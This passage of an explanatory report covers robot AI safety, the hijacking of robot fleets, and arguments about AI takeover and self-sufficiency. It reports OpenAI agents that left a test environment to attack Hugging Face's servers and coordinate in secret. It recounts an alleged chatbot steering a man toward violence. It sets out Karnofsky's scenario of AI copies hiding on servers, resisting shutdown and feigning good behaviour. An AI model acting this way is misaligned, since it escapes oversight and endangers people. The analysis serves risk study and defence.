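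The hardest problem is that harm depends on context. Bleach and ammonia are both ordinary cleaning products, but together they give off toxic gas. Engineers traditionally make robots safe by defining physical states to avoid, such as the arm pressing too hard on a person, and designing the controls to stay out of them. Sinha and colleagues argue that nobody could list every dangerous combination of objects, people and circumstances in a home. Some dangers depend on what happened earlier. If someone loosens the lid of a jar and the robot has no record of it, the robot may pick the jar up by the lid. Other dangers are ones the robot can't sense. A robot that can't detect smells may serve spoiled milk.

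Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model capability gains* that although AI companies concentrate on testing a model before release, its risks may change once someone connects it to cameras and motors. The company that trained the model may know nothing about the robot it ends up in.

### Models that run on the robot

The companies behind the leading chatbots keep their best models on their own servers, which lets them watch for misuse and block users. The Physical AI Safety Institute expects robot makers to move their models onto the robots, as makers of self-driving cars already do, because a slow or broken connection could leave a robot stuck mid-movement. Someone with access to the robot could then alter the model or retrain it to remove its safeguards, and the developer might never find out.

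Sinha and colleagues note that many robot foundation models are for now too large to run entirely on a robot, so they depend on remote servers. This keeps the developer involved, but it also gives attackers a connection to interfere with, and robots already on sale have security flaws.

Smaller models make it easier to run everything on board the robot. Sharrock and colleagues report that Figure AI's system used a language model with only 7 billion parameters, which is far smaller than the leading chatbots and responds faster. The models that became less safe in Alt's tests were the open-weight ones, which a robot maker can install on its own hardware without anyone's permission. Most robots may therefore not use the models with the best safeguards.

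### Methods that have carried over

Some safety methods do work on robots, though the research is young and poorly funded. One is interpretability, examining the activity inside a neural network to work out what it represents. In 2025, researchers from the Physical AI Safety Institute applied it to robot foundation models and found that concepts from the original vision-language model survive the robot training and are connected with the robot's behavior. Researchers can also steer a robot by adjusting this internal activity. It is less clear whether these techniques will work on the action experts in many newer models.

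Safe control, an older branch of robotics, is carrying over as well. One of its methods, Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, starts from a set *F* of states that the robot must avoid. It then calculates a larger set,

*B* = { *x* : every possible course of action from *x* leads into *F* }

An arm swinging towards a glass too fast to brake in time is already in *B*, even though it hasn't touched anything. A safety system can take over just before the robot enters *B*, while failure can still be avoided. Engineers used to describe the states by hand, as positions and speeds. Researchers are now extending the method to the compressed descriptions of a scene that a neural network learns, which could allow *F* to include things like a spilled drink. The calculation still depends on predicting what will happen next, and Sinha and colleagues warn that learned models are bad at predicting events unlike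 any in their training data.

A simpler option is a separate monitor that checks each action before the robot carries it out. Alt suggests this because the models in his tests had flagged the hazard beforehand in 73% of the episodes that ended in a dangerous action. Chen and colleagues tried such a monitor, using a second AI model as the judge, but the judge's blind spots carried over to the robot. They also trained robots on examples of refusal, but the robots relied on superficial cues to tell apart safe and dangerous scenes that looked alike.

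## Hijacking many robots at once

A robot that accepts dangerous instructions can hurt the few people near it. Hijacking a fleet would be much worse, because one attacker would give those instructions to thousands or millions of robots. RAND has published the fullest account of this danger, in which Vermeer and colleagues warn that millions of robots may be "a software update away" from acting for an enemy with advanced AI.

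### RAND's argument

Vermeer and colleagues don't number the steps of their argument, but it comes down to four premises and a conclusion:

1. Robots will become numerous.
2. Many of them will share software, or receive updates through the same channel.
3. Advanced AI will let an attacker break into many robots, and direct them, without a large staff.
4. General-purpose bodies will make each captured robot dangerous.
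5. So one successful attack could cause mass harm.

A hijacked robot has been compared to an "insider threat", a security term for a trusted employee who turns against an organisation. Unlike a burglar, the robot is already in the building, and nobody finds it odd to see it moving about. The argument that hijacked robots could cause a worldwide catastrophe excludes robots that a state builds for its own army, so it depends on somebody taking over machines that belong to other people.

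The table below is a shortened version of RAND's grid, which matches types of attacker to the harm they might do.

| Attacker | Intimidation | Violence | Considerable damage | Catastrophic damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile states | Stalking or threatening leaders, staff and their families | A lasting campaign of violence | An insurgency that uses robots | General warfare |
| Organised groups | Stalking or threatening rival groups | A series of assaults | A terror campaign | Several mass-casualty events |
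| Individuals | Stalking, extortion | Occasional assaults | One mass-casualty event | None given |

The empty cell for individuals doesn't fit well with the rest of the argument, because if AI lets an attacker direct a whole fleet without staff, one person might do what now takes an organised group. The grid also has no row for a misaligned AI acting alone, although Vermeer and colleagues name it elsewhere as a possible attacker.

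Their imagined attack on the ports of Los Angeles and Long Beach belongs in the last column. Besides causing physical damage, it would destroy people's trust in robots. While investigators worked out which failures had let the attacker in, a country that relied on robots might have to manage without many of them.

### Numbers and shared weaknesses

There are already many simple robots but few general-purpose ones. Vermeer and colleagues point out that robots of all kinds far outnumber the US federal workforce and armed forces. This comparison exaggerates the danger, because a manufacturer or network operator can disconnect many hijacked robots at once, so officials wouldn't have to deal with them one by one.

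The evidence that robots share weaknesses is stronger. Most of it concerns Unitree, the maker of the G1 humanoid. Researchers focus on Unitree partly because its robots are cheap and easy to buy, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* (2025). Other companies may therefore have similar flaws that nobody has looked for.

In September 2025 the security researchers Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre disclosed a flaw that gave an attacker full control of four Unitree models, two robot dogs and two humanoids. The attack worked at short range, and an infected robot could find others nearby and take them over without human help. Makris told IEEE Spectrum that an attacker might end up with "an army of robots". According to NVD's *CVE-2025-35027* (2025), a US government database entry, all Unitree models use firmware (the basic software that runs the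 hardware) derived from one codebase, which helps explain why such different machines had the same flaw.

Mayoral-Vilches, Makris and Finisterre (2025), in *Cybersecurity AI*, found that every G1 robot also had the same built-in encryption keys, so what an attacker learns from one robot helps with attacking all the others. They nevertheless described the G1's security architecture as the most mature they had seen in commercial robots.

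The Go1, an older Unitree robot dog, had a problem closer to the one RAND describes, because attackers didn't need to be near it. Axios' *Chinese robotics manufacturer left backdoor in product* (2025) quotes Unitree's explanation that hackers obtained the management key for a cloud service and used it to change data and programs on customers' machines. Unitree said its newer models were unaffected.

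Shipei Qu of Darknavy, a security research firm in Singapore and Shanghai, took over a Unitree humanoid in about a minute, Qiao (2025) reports in *Robots Can Be Hacked in Minutes, Chinese Cybersecurity Experts Warn*. The robot stopped responding to its controller and rushed at the reporter, swinging its fist. In a Darknavy demonstration at GEEKCon, a security event in Shanghai, a hijacked robot passed the attack on to a second one that had no network connection, and the second robot fell within minutes, according to Slashdot's *Researchers Show Some Robots Can Be Hijacked Just Through Spoken Commands*.

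In *Skynet Starter Kit*, the summary of a talk the researchers gave in Hamburg, Qu claims that a combination of flaws gave them complete control over any Unitree robot connected to the internet. An attack over the internet matters more than the short-range one demonstrated in Shanghai, which can spread only where robots are close together. But hijacking a whole fleet to prove the claim would be a crime. Darknavy has demonstrated control only of individual robots, and the claim about the rest depends on their having the same flaws.

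Some of these flaws will last for years. According to heise's *39C3*, Unitree told the team that it could fix one of them, in the robot's radio remote control, only in its next generation of hardware. Robots already sold will presumably keep the flaw until their owners replace them.

Unitree has become more responsive since 2025, when it stopped answering Makris and Finisterre. In 2026 another researcher, Olivier Laflamme, found a new way to take over the G1. *Hack One Robot, Reach the Next* (Paganini, 2026) reports that Unitree fixed the part of the problem in its cloud service within about two months and paid him a reward. *Hacked robots and AI codebreakers* (Modern Robotics, 2026) adds that the company released new firmware for the robot itself in September, though Laflamme hasn't checked that it works. His attack could also spread between robots, but he tested this on only two, in the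 same room.

Shark robot vacuums are the largest fleet known to have had a common flaw. A researcher who calls himself tokay0 found that someone with one of the vacuums could send commands to others across a region of the company's cloud service, according to The Hacker News' *Unpatched Shark Vacuum Flaw Could Let Attackers Control Other Vacuums Region-Wide* (2026). In 24 hours he saw 1,517,605 Shark vacuums in one region, and replies from 673,816 of them suggested they would carry out commands. He took control only of vacuums he had bought himself. Digital Trends' *An unpatched Shark vacuum flaw could put your smart home at risk* cautions that the replies don't confirm that an attacker could have controlled all of them.

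### Whether AI makes attacks scalable

Someone hijacking a fleet of robots would need AI both to break into them and to tell each one what to do. AI has advanced further in breaking into robots than in directing them.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests leading AI models on hacking tasks and compares the results with the time a human expert would need. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* looks at the longest tasks that models can complete with 80% reliability. In February 2026 the Institute estimated that this length had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. If *L*₀ is the length at the start, then after *t* months it is

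*L* = *L*₀ × 2^(*t*/4.7)

This gives nearly a sixfold increase in a year. Two later models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, did substantially better than the trend predicted.

The Institute also has models attack simulated company networks. By May 2026, a version of Mythos Preview had completed a 32-step attack in 6 of 10 attempts. It had also completed a second attack, which no model had done before, in 3 of 10 attempts. The networks were small and undefended, and the models started with some access to them. The Institute acknowledges that its results don't show how models would perform against defended systems.

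In July 2026, OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for download, including robot foundation models. The agents, AI programs that carry out long tasks on their own, were supposed to stay inside a test environment. About 700 agents attacked Hugging Face over six days, and about 1,200 exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. These counts come from an investigation by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, as reported in Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

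According to Fortune (2026), Hugging Face counted 17,600 actions by the agents and found that most failed, but that together they gradually opened a way in. A human attacker might have given up, but software can easily keep trying. The break-in is better evidence for RAND's premise than any test on a simulated network, because the servers were real and in use.

The agents were trying to get past a hacking test, though, not to do damage, and whenever they issued a destructive command to Hugging Face's cloud systems, they used a setting that only simulates the result. They also attacked just one company, while someone who wanted to hijack robots from many manufacturers would have to break into several. The incident is more worrying as evidence about misaligned AI, because nobody had asked for the attack. Axios reports that Anthropic and Meta have since said their models also hacked real systems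 during testing.

A hijacker who captured a fleet of robots would still have to direct it. One person with a remote control can operate one robot, so a thousand robots would require a thousand operators, or an AI that could replace them. The robots' own models might be enough for simple tasks, since they take instructions in plain language and often accept dangerous ones. Coordinating thousands of robots across a city would be much harder. Vermeer and colleagues assume that AGI will do this, but today's robot models often fail at long household tasks.

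### How dangerous each captured robot would be

Vermeer and colleagues acknowledge that a hacked robot vacuum could do much less harm than a hacked humanoid. In their view, the worst case is a robot that can move about freely, use its hands well and run an AGI on its own computer, because it could continue an attack without further instructions.

No robot like that exists. The G1 weighs about 40 kilograms, and Laflamme warns that an attacker could spy through its cameras and microphones or turn off its collision detection, which might cause serious injuries. But SemiAnalysis, a technology research firm, reports that people in the industry don't consider Unitree's humanoids useful beyond entertainment and research. Robots that can't do skilled work can't carry out skilled sabotage, though a hijacker could still make them run into people.

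Driverless vehicles and drones are more dangerous than general-purpose robots for now, because they are heavier or faster and there are more of them. They also do much of the damage in the port scenario, so that scenario is partly an argument about vehicles. A capable general-purpose robot could also use tools and controls designed for people. In a power station, for example, it could do whatever an employee with the same access could.

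### How many robots one attack might reach

A simple sum shows which assumptions matter most. Let *N* be the number of robots in the fleet, *s* the share with a common flaw, and *r* the share of those that the attacker reaches before somebody fixes it. The number of captured robots is then

*H* = *N* × *s* × *r*

The table applies this to three fleets. Nobody hijacked the vacuums or the humanoids, and the last row is entirely imaginary.

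| Fleet | *N* | *s* | *r* | *H* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shark vacuums in one region | 1,517,605 (observed) | 44.4% (inferred from replies) | 50% (assumed) | about 337,000 |
| Humanoids made from 2024 to mid-2026 | 45,000 (highest estimates) | one third (assumed) | 10% (assumed) | 1,500 |
| Future general-purpose robots | 10 million (assumed) | 20% (assumed) | 50% (assumed) | 1 million |

Darknavy's figure for the humanoids would be higher. According to heise, the researchers said Unitree had sold more than 50,000 G1s alone, but that number is hard to reconcile with shipment estimates for the whole industry.

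The least certain number is *r*, because it depends on how fast the attack spreads and how soon a fix arrives. Suppose 2 million robots have the flaw, and the attack starts with one robot and spreads from machine to machine. Capturing a million takes about 20 doublings. If the number of captured robots doubles every hour, the attacker has a million in less than a day. If it doubles every week, a fix that arrives after two months stops the attack at about 400 robots. Real attacks slow down as they run out of robots to infect, but the speed of spread still matters far more than small differences in fleet size.

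Two months is quick by the industry's standards. The Hacker News reports that tokay0 sent the details to SharkNinja, the vacuums' manufacturer, on 11 March, and Modern Robotics dates the fix to 20 July, 131 days later. An attack that spreads by short-range radio might move slowly, since most robots are not close to another of the same make. One that used the manufacturer's update channel could reach every connected robot almost at once. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate, even though CrowdStrike withdrew it after 78 minutes. A malicious update could spread just as fast.

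### Obstacles for an attacker

The variety of robots limits the damage that a hijacking could do worldwide. More than 300 exhibitors showed over 3,000 products at the World Robot Conference in Beijing in August 2026, according to Xinhua's *China Focus* (2026), and no single flaw would affect them all. But this variety does not protect the customers of a careless manufacturer. *Cybersecurity of Teleoperated Quadruped Robots* (2026), a survey of research on four-legged robots, describes the differences in security between companies as stark and finds that Unitree's flaws affect its entire fleet.

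The variety of robot software may also decline. A few companies could come to dominate the market, as has happened with phone software, or robots of different makes could run the same foundation model, such as the "shared brain" that Skild AI is developing. Vermeer and colleagues worry particularly about American dependence on Chinese suppliers, a concern that is also behind bills in the US Congress against Chinese robots. A government that could make its own manufacturers send out a malicious update wouldn't need to find a security flaw.

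A stronger objection is that ordinary security practices could reduce the risk. Vermeer and colleagues largely agree, writing that existing practices could mitigate the risks in most settings "if properly applied". Without any new science, manufacturers could give each robot its own keys, make it reject updates that lack a valid digital signature, and send each update to a few robots before the rest.

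Robot companies often don't apply these practices properly. In December 2026 the Robotic Hacking Community, a group linked to the hacker conference DEF CON, launched a database of known flaws. Modern Robotics reports that only 127 of its 255 robot flaws, about half, had a confirmed fix, compared with 90% of flaws in AI software. An attacker could exploit about two thirds of the robot flaws over a network without logging in. Some manufacturers may fix flaws without announcing it, so the true share could be higher. But Qiao found in late 2025 that Deep Robotics and EngineAI, two of Unitree's Chinese competitors, had no security department.

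AI will help defenders as well. In a test by Anthropic, its Claude models found 11 of 21 known historical software bugs without hints, according to Modern Robotics. A manufacturer that runs such a search before selling its robots could fix many flaws before an attacker finds them. The search would help less with robots already in use, because their owners may never install the fixes.

Batteries would limit how long an attack could last. A humanoid that runs for about five hours could do a lot of damage in that time, but it would have to keep recharging to occupy a city for a month. The authorities could cut the power to charging stations, though this would also disrupt everyone else who uses the same supply. The need to recharge makes an insurgency, one of the entries in RAND's grid, much less plausible than a single attack lasting a few hours.

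People would also fight back. They can lock doors, push over a humanoid that weighs less than they do, and ask the manufacturer to disconnect it. This works best if they notice early and can still stop the robot. Early signs can be missed, as they were in the Hugging Face attack, where OpenAI now says that some of the signals it missed "could have triggered an earlier response". Operators may also lose control of the robot. Spain's national cybersecurity agency has published an advisory about the Vision 60, a robot dog that armed forces use. Modern Robotics reports that a flaw in the robot could let an attacker on the local network shut out the real operator, and that the agency knew of no fix.

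These obstacles make a successful attack on millions of general-purpose robots unlikely in the next few years. They offer less protection against an attack on one manufacturer's fleet, which could still kill many people if the robots were strong, common and close to the public.

### From a national disaster to a global catastrophe

Vermeer and colleagues work through only American examples, so a global catastrophe would take something more than the attacks they describe.

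Direct violence by hijacked robots would be very unlikely to cause a global catastrophe. If "a large part of humanity" means a tenth, or about 800 million people, the million hijacked robots in the imaginary example would have to kill 800 people each before their batteries ran out or anyone stopped them. Even 100 million robots would have to kill eight people each in that time.

Indirect harm is a more serious possibility. If robots did most of the farming, transport and repair work in many countries, an attack on all of them at once could interrupt the supply of food, water and electricity for billions of people. Disconnecting the robots, the usual response, would then make the shortages worse, and there might be too few trained people to take over. For this to happen, the world would have to depend on robots far more than it does now, robots in many countries would have to share the same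 weakness, and the interruption would have to last for months. This is conjecture, but it gives countries a reason to keep people doing some essential work.

Hijacked robots could also lead to catastrophe by starting a nuclear war. Two nuclear-armed states might go to war if one hijacked robots to attack the other, or if one wrongly blamed the other for someone else's attack. Nuclear weapons would then cause the catastrophe, and hijacked robots would be one of many ways the war could have started.

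Few human attackers would want a global catastrophe, since a state hopes to survive its own attack and a criminal group needs victims who can pay. A misaligned AI might not have these reasons to hold back. But it would depend on the power stations, chip factories and repair workers that such an attack would put at risk, unless robots could run and maintain everything it needed.

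## Whether AI could act and survive without human help

One of the better reasons to doubt that a misaligned AI would wipe out humanity is that it would still need people. Without a body, it would have to persuade, pay or deceive them into acting for it in the physical world. It would also need them to run the power stations, mines and chip factories that keep its computers working. Even a fairly clumsy robot could do some physical tasks in place of a human helper, but an AI could survive without people only if robots could run and repair a large part of the industrial economy.

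### Getting people to act

Chatbots can already influence what people do. In March 2026 the father of Jonathan Gavalas, a 36-year-old from Florida who died by suicide in October 2025, sued Google over his son's death. According to CBS News' *Google faces first lawsuit alleging its AI chatbot encouraged a Florida man*, the family's lawyers say that Google's chatbot, Gemini, drew Gavalas into the delusion that it was his sentient "AI wife", sent him on "missions", and encouraged him to kill himself.

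The Miami Herald reports the lawyers' claim that, in one mission, Gemini told Gavalas to intercept a humanoid robot that was being flown into Miami International Airport and would become the chatbot's body. He was supposed to stage a "catastrophic accident" at a storage centre near the airport and, as O'Brien (2026) reports in *Google Gemini was a deadly ‘AI wife’ for this 36-year-old*, leave no records or witnesses. Gavalas allegedly went there with knives on 29 September, but no truck arrived, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google Gemini Accused of Coaching Florida Man to Suicide*. The companies and places in the instructions were real, but the delivery seems to have been made up.

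These are allegations in a family's lawsuit. Google replied that it designs Gemini not to encourage violence or self-harm, and that Gemini had identified itself as an AI and referred Gavalas to a crisis hotline many times. Even if the allegations are all true, they would not prove that Gemini had a plan of its own, because a chatbot that was only continuing a user's story could produce the same messages. They would still show that a chatbot can get someone to travel to a real place and prepare for violence. An attack on a whole country would be much harder to arrange, because it would take many people working together for months.

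Paying people might be more dependable than deluding them. In the comments of Understanding AI, a newsletter by the journalist Timothy B. Lee, readers suggested several ways an AI could get people to work for it. A person can earn money in a remote job and hire people in a city they have never visited, and an AI could do the same. It could also blackmail someone. Another reader described a warehouse where employees pack whatever items a computer lists. An AI that took over that computer could send goods anywhere, and the employees would have no reason to be suspicious.

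### Karnofsky's argument

Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell, argues that AI systems could overcome their lack of bodies on a much larger scale. In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, an essay on his blog Cold Takes, he asks what would happen if AI systems turned against people, setting aside whether they ever would. He defines "defeat" as killing, enslaving or forcibly containing everyone. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had already described how an AI far more intelligent than people might do this by inventing new weapons. Karnofsky thinks AI of roughly human ability would be enough, because there could be so many copies of it.

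His estimate uses figures from an earlier report by Ajeya Cotra, the researcher who later proposed the idea of self-sufficient AI. Training an AI takes far more computing than running it, so whoever trains one has enough hardware to run a great many copies. If training takes *C* operations and each copy needs *c* operations per second, the same amount of computing could run

*N* = *C* / (*c* × 31.5 million)

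copies for a year, since a year has about 31.5 million seconds. Karnofsky assumes an AI that arrives around 2036 and can do more or less anything a person can do from a computer. With *C* at 10³⁰ and *c* at 10¹⁴, *N* is about 300 million, or 6% of the world's working-age population. The copies could then earn money to rent more hardware and look for ways to use it more efficiently.

These numbers are very uncertain. If each copy needed ten times as much computing, there would be only 30 million. One reader objected that the developer might spend its whole budget on training and have no money left to run the copies. Karnofsky answered that a developer with such a valuable system could probably raise the same amount again.

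Karnofsky argues that three hundred million AIs without bodies could still recruit human allies, operate robots and military equipment remotely, and make money through research and trading. He compares them to a huge population of skilled people on another planet who are trying to bring down civilisation using only the internet. Most people would find that alarming even though the attackers were not physically on Earth.

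An obvious defence is to turn off the servers. A Cold Takes appendix, which Karnofsky calls speculative, considers how AI systems might prevent this. They would need at least one "headquarters", a property where they could run computers and factories without anyone shutting them down. Human allies might rent it in their own names, or the AI systems might secretly use a company's servers while appearing to do their normal work. In his main scenario, people have built many AI systems because they are profitable, and many already operate cars, robots and drones. The systems mostly behave well until they have a real chance of winning.

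Lee replied to this argument in the comments on Understanding AI. He supposed that an AI had a trillion dollars and the equivalent of a million workers, and asked how it would build an army. He argued that a large factory would need a permit in most developed countries, and that the local authorities would want to meet the chief executive. The workers would realise they were building killer robots, and somebody would tell the government. A factory on a remote island would need ports and an airport first, and the deliveries would attract attention. Small secret workshops could make a lot of light weapons, but Lee doubts that they could make the heavy equipment needed to win a global war.

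This objection is strong if the AI starts with no factories, but weaker against Karnofsky's main scenario, in which people have already built the robots and put AI in charge of them. Lee agrees that AI could be dangerous if people put it in charge of everything, so he wants to keep it away from weapons and key infrastructure. He and Karnofsky therefore disagree more about how an AI would get millions of robots than about what it could do with them.

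Another objection is that the AI systems might not cooperate with each other. A reader of Karnofsky's essay pointed out that even a small difference in goals could set powerful systems against each other, and that people would have good reason to unite against an AI takeover. Karnofsky replied that developers would probably train the systems in similar ways, which could make them more like one another than like people. He thinks this is reasonably likely but gives no number. His calculation works only if most of the copies are on the same side.

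The comparison with another planet is also imperfect because people there would have their own power stations, whereas AI systems run on ours. Recruiting helpers might let them win a conflict, but they would still need someone to keep the electricity on afterwards.

### RAND's study of extinction

*On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, a RAND study from May 2025, examined what an AI would need in order to kill everyone. Its lead author, Michael Vermeer, also led RAND's paper on robots. He explains in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that the team of a scientist, an engineer and a mathematician started with the sceptical hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat. They tried to disprove it by examining nuclear war, engineered disease and climate change.

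The team asked only whether an AI could kill every person, not whether it would try. A war that killed billions would be a global catastrophe, but it would not count in their study.

An AI could not kill everyone with nuclear weapons. Nine countries have more than 12,000 warheads, but people are too numerous and too spread out for the explosions to reach them all. Even if an AI targeted the places with the most fuel to burn, the fires would produce less ash than the impact that killed the dinosaurs. There are also too few warheads to contaminate all the world's farmland.

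Disease was harder to dismiss. If a pathogen killed 99.99% of 8 billion people, the number of survivors would be

8,000,000,000 × (1 − 0.9999) = 800,000

and the team thought a few thousand might be enough for humanity to recover. They believed that a combination of engineered pathogens could probably come closer to killing everyone, but isolated communities would shut themselves off, and an AI would have to find and kill them some other way. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity*, which quotes the study at length, gives its verdict that the team could not tell whether this was a likely extinction risk and could not rule it out.

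Ordinary global warming would leave people somewhere to live, even if only near the poles. But some industrial gases trap far more heat than carbon dioxide and last for hundreds or thousands of years. Vermeer says a few hundred million tonnes of them, less than the world produces in plastic each year, could make the whole planet uninhabitable. The team accepted this as a true extinction threat and possibly a counterexample to their hypothesis. They also said AI's part in it was unclear, since someone would have to produce the gases on a huge scale and hide the work from international monitoring.

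According to the study, an AI would need all four of the following to cause extinction: the aim of doing so, control over the relevant physical systems, the ability to persuade or deceive people for long enough, and the ability to keep working without human maintenance. General-purpose robots would help with the second and fourth. In the study's pathogen scenario, an AI would need either human assistance or "generally capable robotics" to act physically. It would also need some way to keep its computers running after the people who maintain them had died.

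An AI trying to kill everyone would need to keep its infrastructure running even if it didn't care about its own survival. According to the study, as quoted in The Sociable, the infrastructure AI depends on "would almost certainly shut down" once enough people had died. If that happened before the AI reached the last isolated communities, the people there would survive.

The nuclear result is the most convincing part of the study because it depends on the number of warheads and the area of farmland, which intelligence can't change. The three researchers' failure to find a plausible plan is weaker evidence, since an AI might think of one they did not. The team also acknowledged that an attacker could combine methods, such as by using nuclear weapons on the survivors of a pandemic, and that a small surviving population would be more vulnerable to the next disaster.

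*Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction*, from the nonprofit Existential Risk Observatory, objects instead that an AI which already controlled the world could order one part of the population to kill another, as human rulers have done in genocides. It also argues that the AI would not need to hurry. This is a good reply to the idea that survivors in hiding would be safe, because the AI could use human labour for as long as it took to build replacements. But the argument assumes that the AI has already taken control, and something other than people would still eventually have to maintain the machines.

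### Self-sufficient AI

In *Self-sufficient AI*, Cotra (2026) defines a self-sufficient AI population as a set of AI systems, along with the chips, factories, power supply and robots they need, that could keep making more copies of itself indefinitely if every human suddenly died. Cotra, who works at METR and has a professional interest in whether AI could take over the world, proposed this milestone partly because people disagree so much about what counts as AGI.

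To stay switched on, the AI systems would have to keep repairing and replacing their power lines, buildings and computers. To grow, they would eventually have to mine high-purity quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch chips, build data centres and construct new power stations. Over a longer period, they would have to find new materials as the old ones ran short, cope with their own pollution, and prepare for rare dangers such as severe solar storms. Cotra says this would require science well beyond what people know today.

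An AI could be clever enough to do all this and still not be self-sufficient. If people still built and maintained the power stations, the AI might not have enough robots to take over in time. Cotra thinks this gap would close quickly, because AI companies and chip makers would race to automate work that AI could do faster and more cheaply. She doubts that regulation, habit or physical bottlenecks would delay automation within the AI industry by more than a couple of years.

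In a later post on her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, Cotra describes the stages in between. Let *Y* be what an industry produces now, with people and machines working together. Let *Y*ₘ be what the machines would produce alone and *Y*ₕ what the people would produce alone. Her three milestones are then:

| Milestone | Condition | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Adequacy | *Y*ₘ > 0 | The machines can produce something without people, however slowly |
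| Parity | *Y*ₘ > *Y*ₕ | Losing the machines would reduce output more than losing the people |
| Supremacy | *Y*ₘ > *Y* | Output would rise if the people left |

In every major industry today, machines would produce nothing without people. Tractors and combine harvesters have multiplied what a farmer can grow, but with nobody to run them they would stand idle and the crops would fail. Machines have already reached supremacy in chess, where a human partner only slows a program down.

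Bare self-sufficiency requires slightly more than adequacy across the whole process of making and powering AI, because the machines have to produce enough to replace everything that wears out and still expand. Cotra expects AI to become adequate at AI research first, within a couple of years, and then to speed up that research so much that the resulting systems could learn physical skills from far less data than today's systems need. She thinks the remaining work would mostly be putting AI into enough places and making enough robots for it to control.

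### How soon it might happen

In *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, a debate in Asterisk magazine, Cotra thinks self-sufficient AI could arrive within five years and is more likely than not to arrive within ten. Lee puts the chance at less than 10% within 20 years. His median estimate is 50 years, and he sees a 10% to 20% chance that it never happens.

Lee relies mainly on the history of machines that seemed nearly ready. Six years before the debate, he visited a university where small wheeled robots from Starship delivered lunches at four miles an hour. They worked well, and he wrote that they seemed about to spread everywhere. The company has grown a lot since then, but its robots are still not everywhere, even though the hardware needed no major breakthrough. Waymo's driverless taxis also work, but the company will still need years to build enough cars and get approvals. Lee expects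 humanoids to take 10 to 20 years to go from a prototype with all the relevant human abilities to 100 million or more affordable, easily repaired robots.

Cotra replies that people already make thousands of humanoids a year. She thinks software limits these robots more than hardware does, so better AI could make existing ones far more useful. Lee thinks the hardware is inadequate too, partly because of Rodney Brooks's argument about touch. If Brooks's forecast about dexterity is right, robots are unlikely to make AI self-sufficient within Cotra's ten years.

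Lee also worries that robot bodies wear out quickly. A human body can work for decades and heal its own cuts, whereas a prototype robot may run for an hour or two on a battery and need repairs after a few days. Cotra asked whether a clear trend of production doubling every year would settle the matter. Lee said that manufacturing costs fall fairly predictably once such a trend begins, but repair costs may not fall with them. A robot that has to go back to the factory every week because an elbow motor wears out is not worth buying.

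Breakdowns would stop an AI from being self-sufficient if repairs took up all of its robots' labour. Suppose a robot works for *t* hours on average before it fails, and each repair, including making the spare parts, takes *r* hours of robot labour. Repairs then take up *r*/*t* of all robot labour. A robot that works around the clock and fails once a week has a *t* of 168. If each repair takes 8 hours, repairs use about 5% of the labour, which an AI could sustain. If each takes 168 hours or more, the robots can't keep up with their own breakdowns. Lee accepts that an AI that needed only a thousand bodies could cope with weekly failures by constantly repairing or replacing its robots. But the robots would have to be able to do every kind of repair, and their hands are weakest at that work.

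Cotra suggested an easier milestone, in which a thousand unskilled people keep an AI population going by wearing cameras and earpieces and doing what the AI tells them, while millions of robots do the rest of the physical work. Lee agreed that AI might run a society this way a decade or more before it could do without people, but he thought it would take tens of millions of workers because the tasks are scattered around the world. People climb telephone poles, crawl under buildings to connect cables, and work in mines and forests. If a mine in Chile needs someone for the 1% of the job that robots can't do, a helper in Taiwan can't do it.

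If keeping AI running took 100 million jobs and robots learned to do 99% of each, the remaining work would fill only a million full-time jobs. But if that work arose in 100 million places, often without warning, a million people could not reach it all in time.

Clara Collier, who moderated the debate, added that chips and electricity are hard to separate from the rest of the economy, because they depend on thousands of other products. Companies have more reason to automate a chip factory than an obscure supplier. Cotra expects general-purpose robots to solve this problem. Programmers once automated chess and arithmetic separately, but language models learned coding, conversation and essay writing together, from very broad training data. She expects physical work to follow the same pattern.

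Lee thinks specialised machines will stay cheaper for most jobs, with people carrying parts to them, unloading vehicles and making repairs. Companies would then automate 95% to 99% of a job and hire someone for the rest. This is a serious problem for Cotra's view that the profit motive will lead to full automation, because the last 1% may be the most expensive part to automate.

Some skills depend on tacit knowledge, which isn't written down anywhere. Lee thinks it's quite possible that if every employee in the chip industry disappeared, the rest of humanity would need decades to restart production, even with the machines and textbooks still there. His reason is that thousands of people in Taiwan know things such as which settings keep one particular machine from failing. An AI would have similar difficulty unless it had learned those things beforehand.

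Cotra replies that companies will train AI on this knowledge because automating the work is profitable. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most advanced chips, already struggles to meet demand from AI companies, and new factories in the US are short of trained staff. She also argues that AI may become so good at learning that it could read the textbooks, do the job badly at first, and improve by trial and error. Lee agrees that more factories would be profitable but suspects that existing factories have already automated most of their routine tasks, and that the remaining work depends on knowledge that is hard to pass on.

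Trial and error would be slower if people were already gone, since mistakes might damage machines that only they had known how to replace. An AI that planned ahead could avoid some of this trial and error by learning the work while people were still there to teach it.

The debate is largely about whether much more intelligent AI would shorten delays in the physical world. Lee's examples come from a time when people did nearly all the engineering, so millions of AI researchers may be able to do more than those examples suggest. But they would still have to wait for concrete to set and for motors to wear out in durability tests. Cotra's forecast of ten years assumes that AI will soon improve dramatically, so readers who doubt that it will improve that much have little reason to accept the forecast.

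Both say what would change their minds. Cotra would expect later dates if robot software stopped improving or if robots and other machines didn't take over more of the work of producing AI. Lee would expect earlier dates if the number of humanoids rose quickly, even if they weren't very good. Reliable robots with poor hands could still do a lot of work if people redesigned machines with bigger knobs. Recent growth in humanoid shipments counts slightly against Lee's view, but few of those robots do ordinary work, and cost and repair matter at least as much to him as the number of robots.

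### Whether robots are necessary

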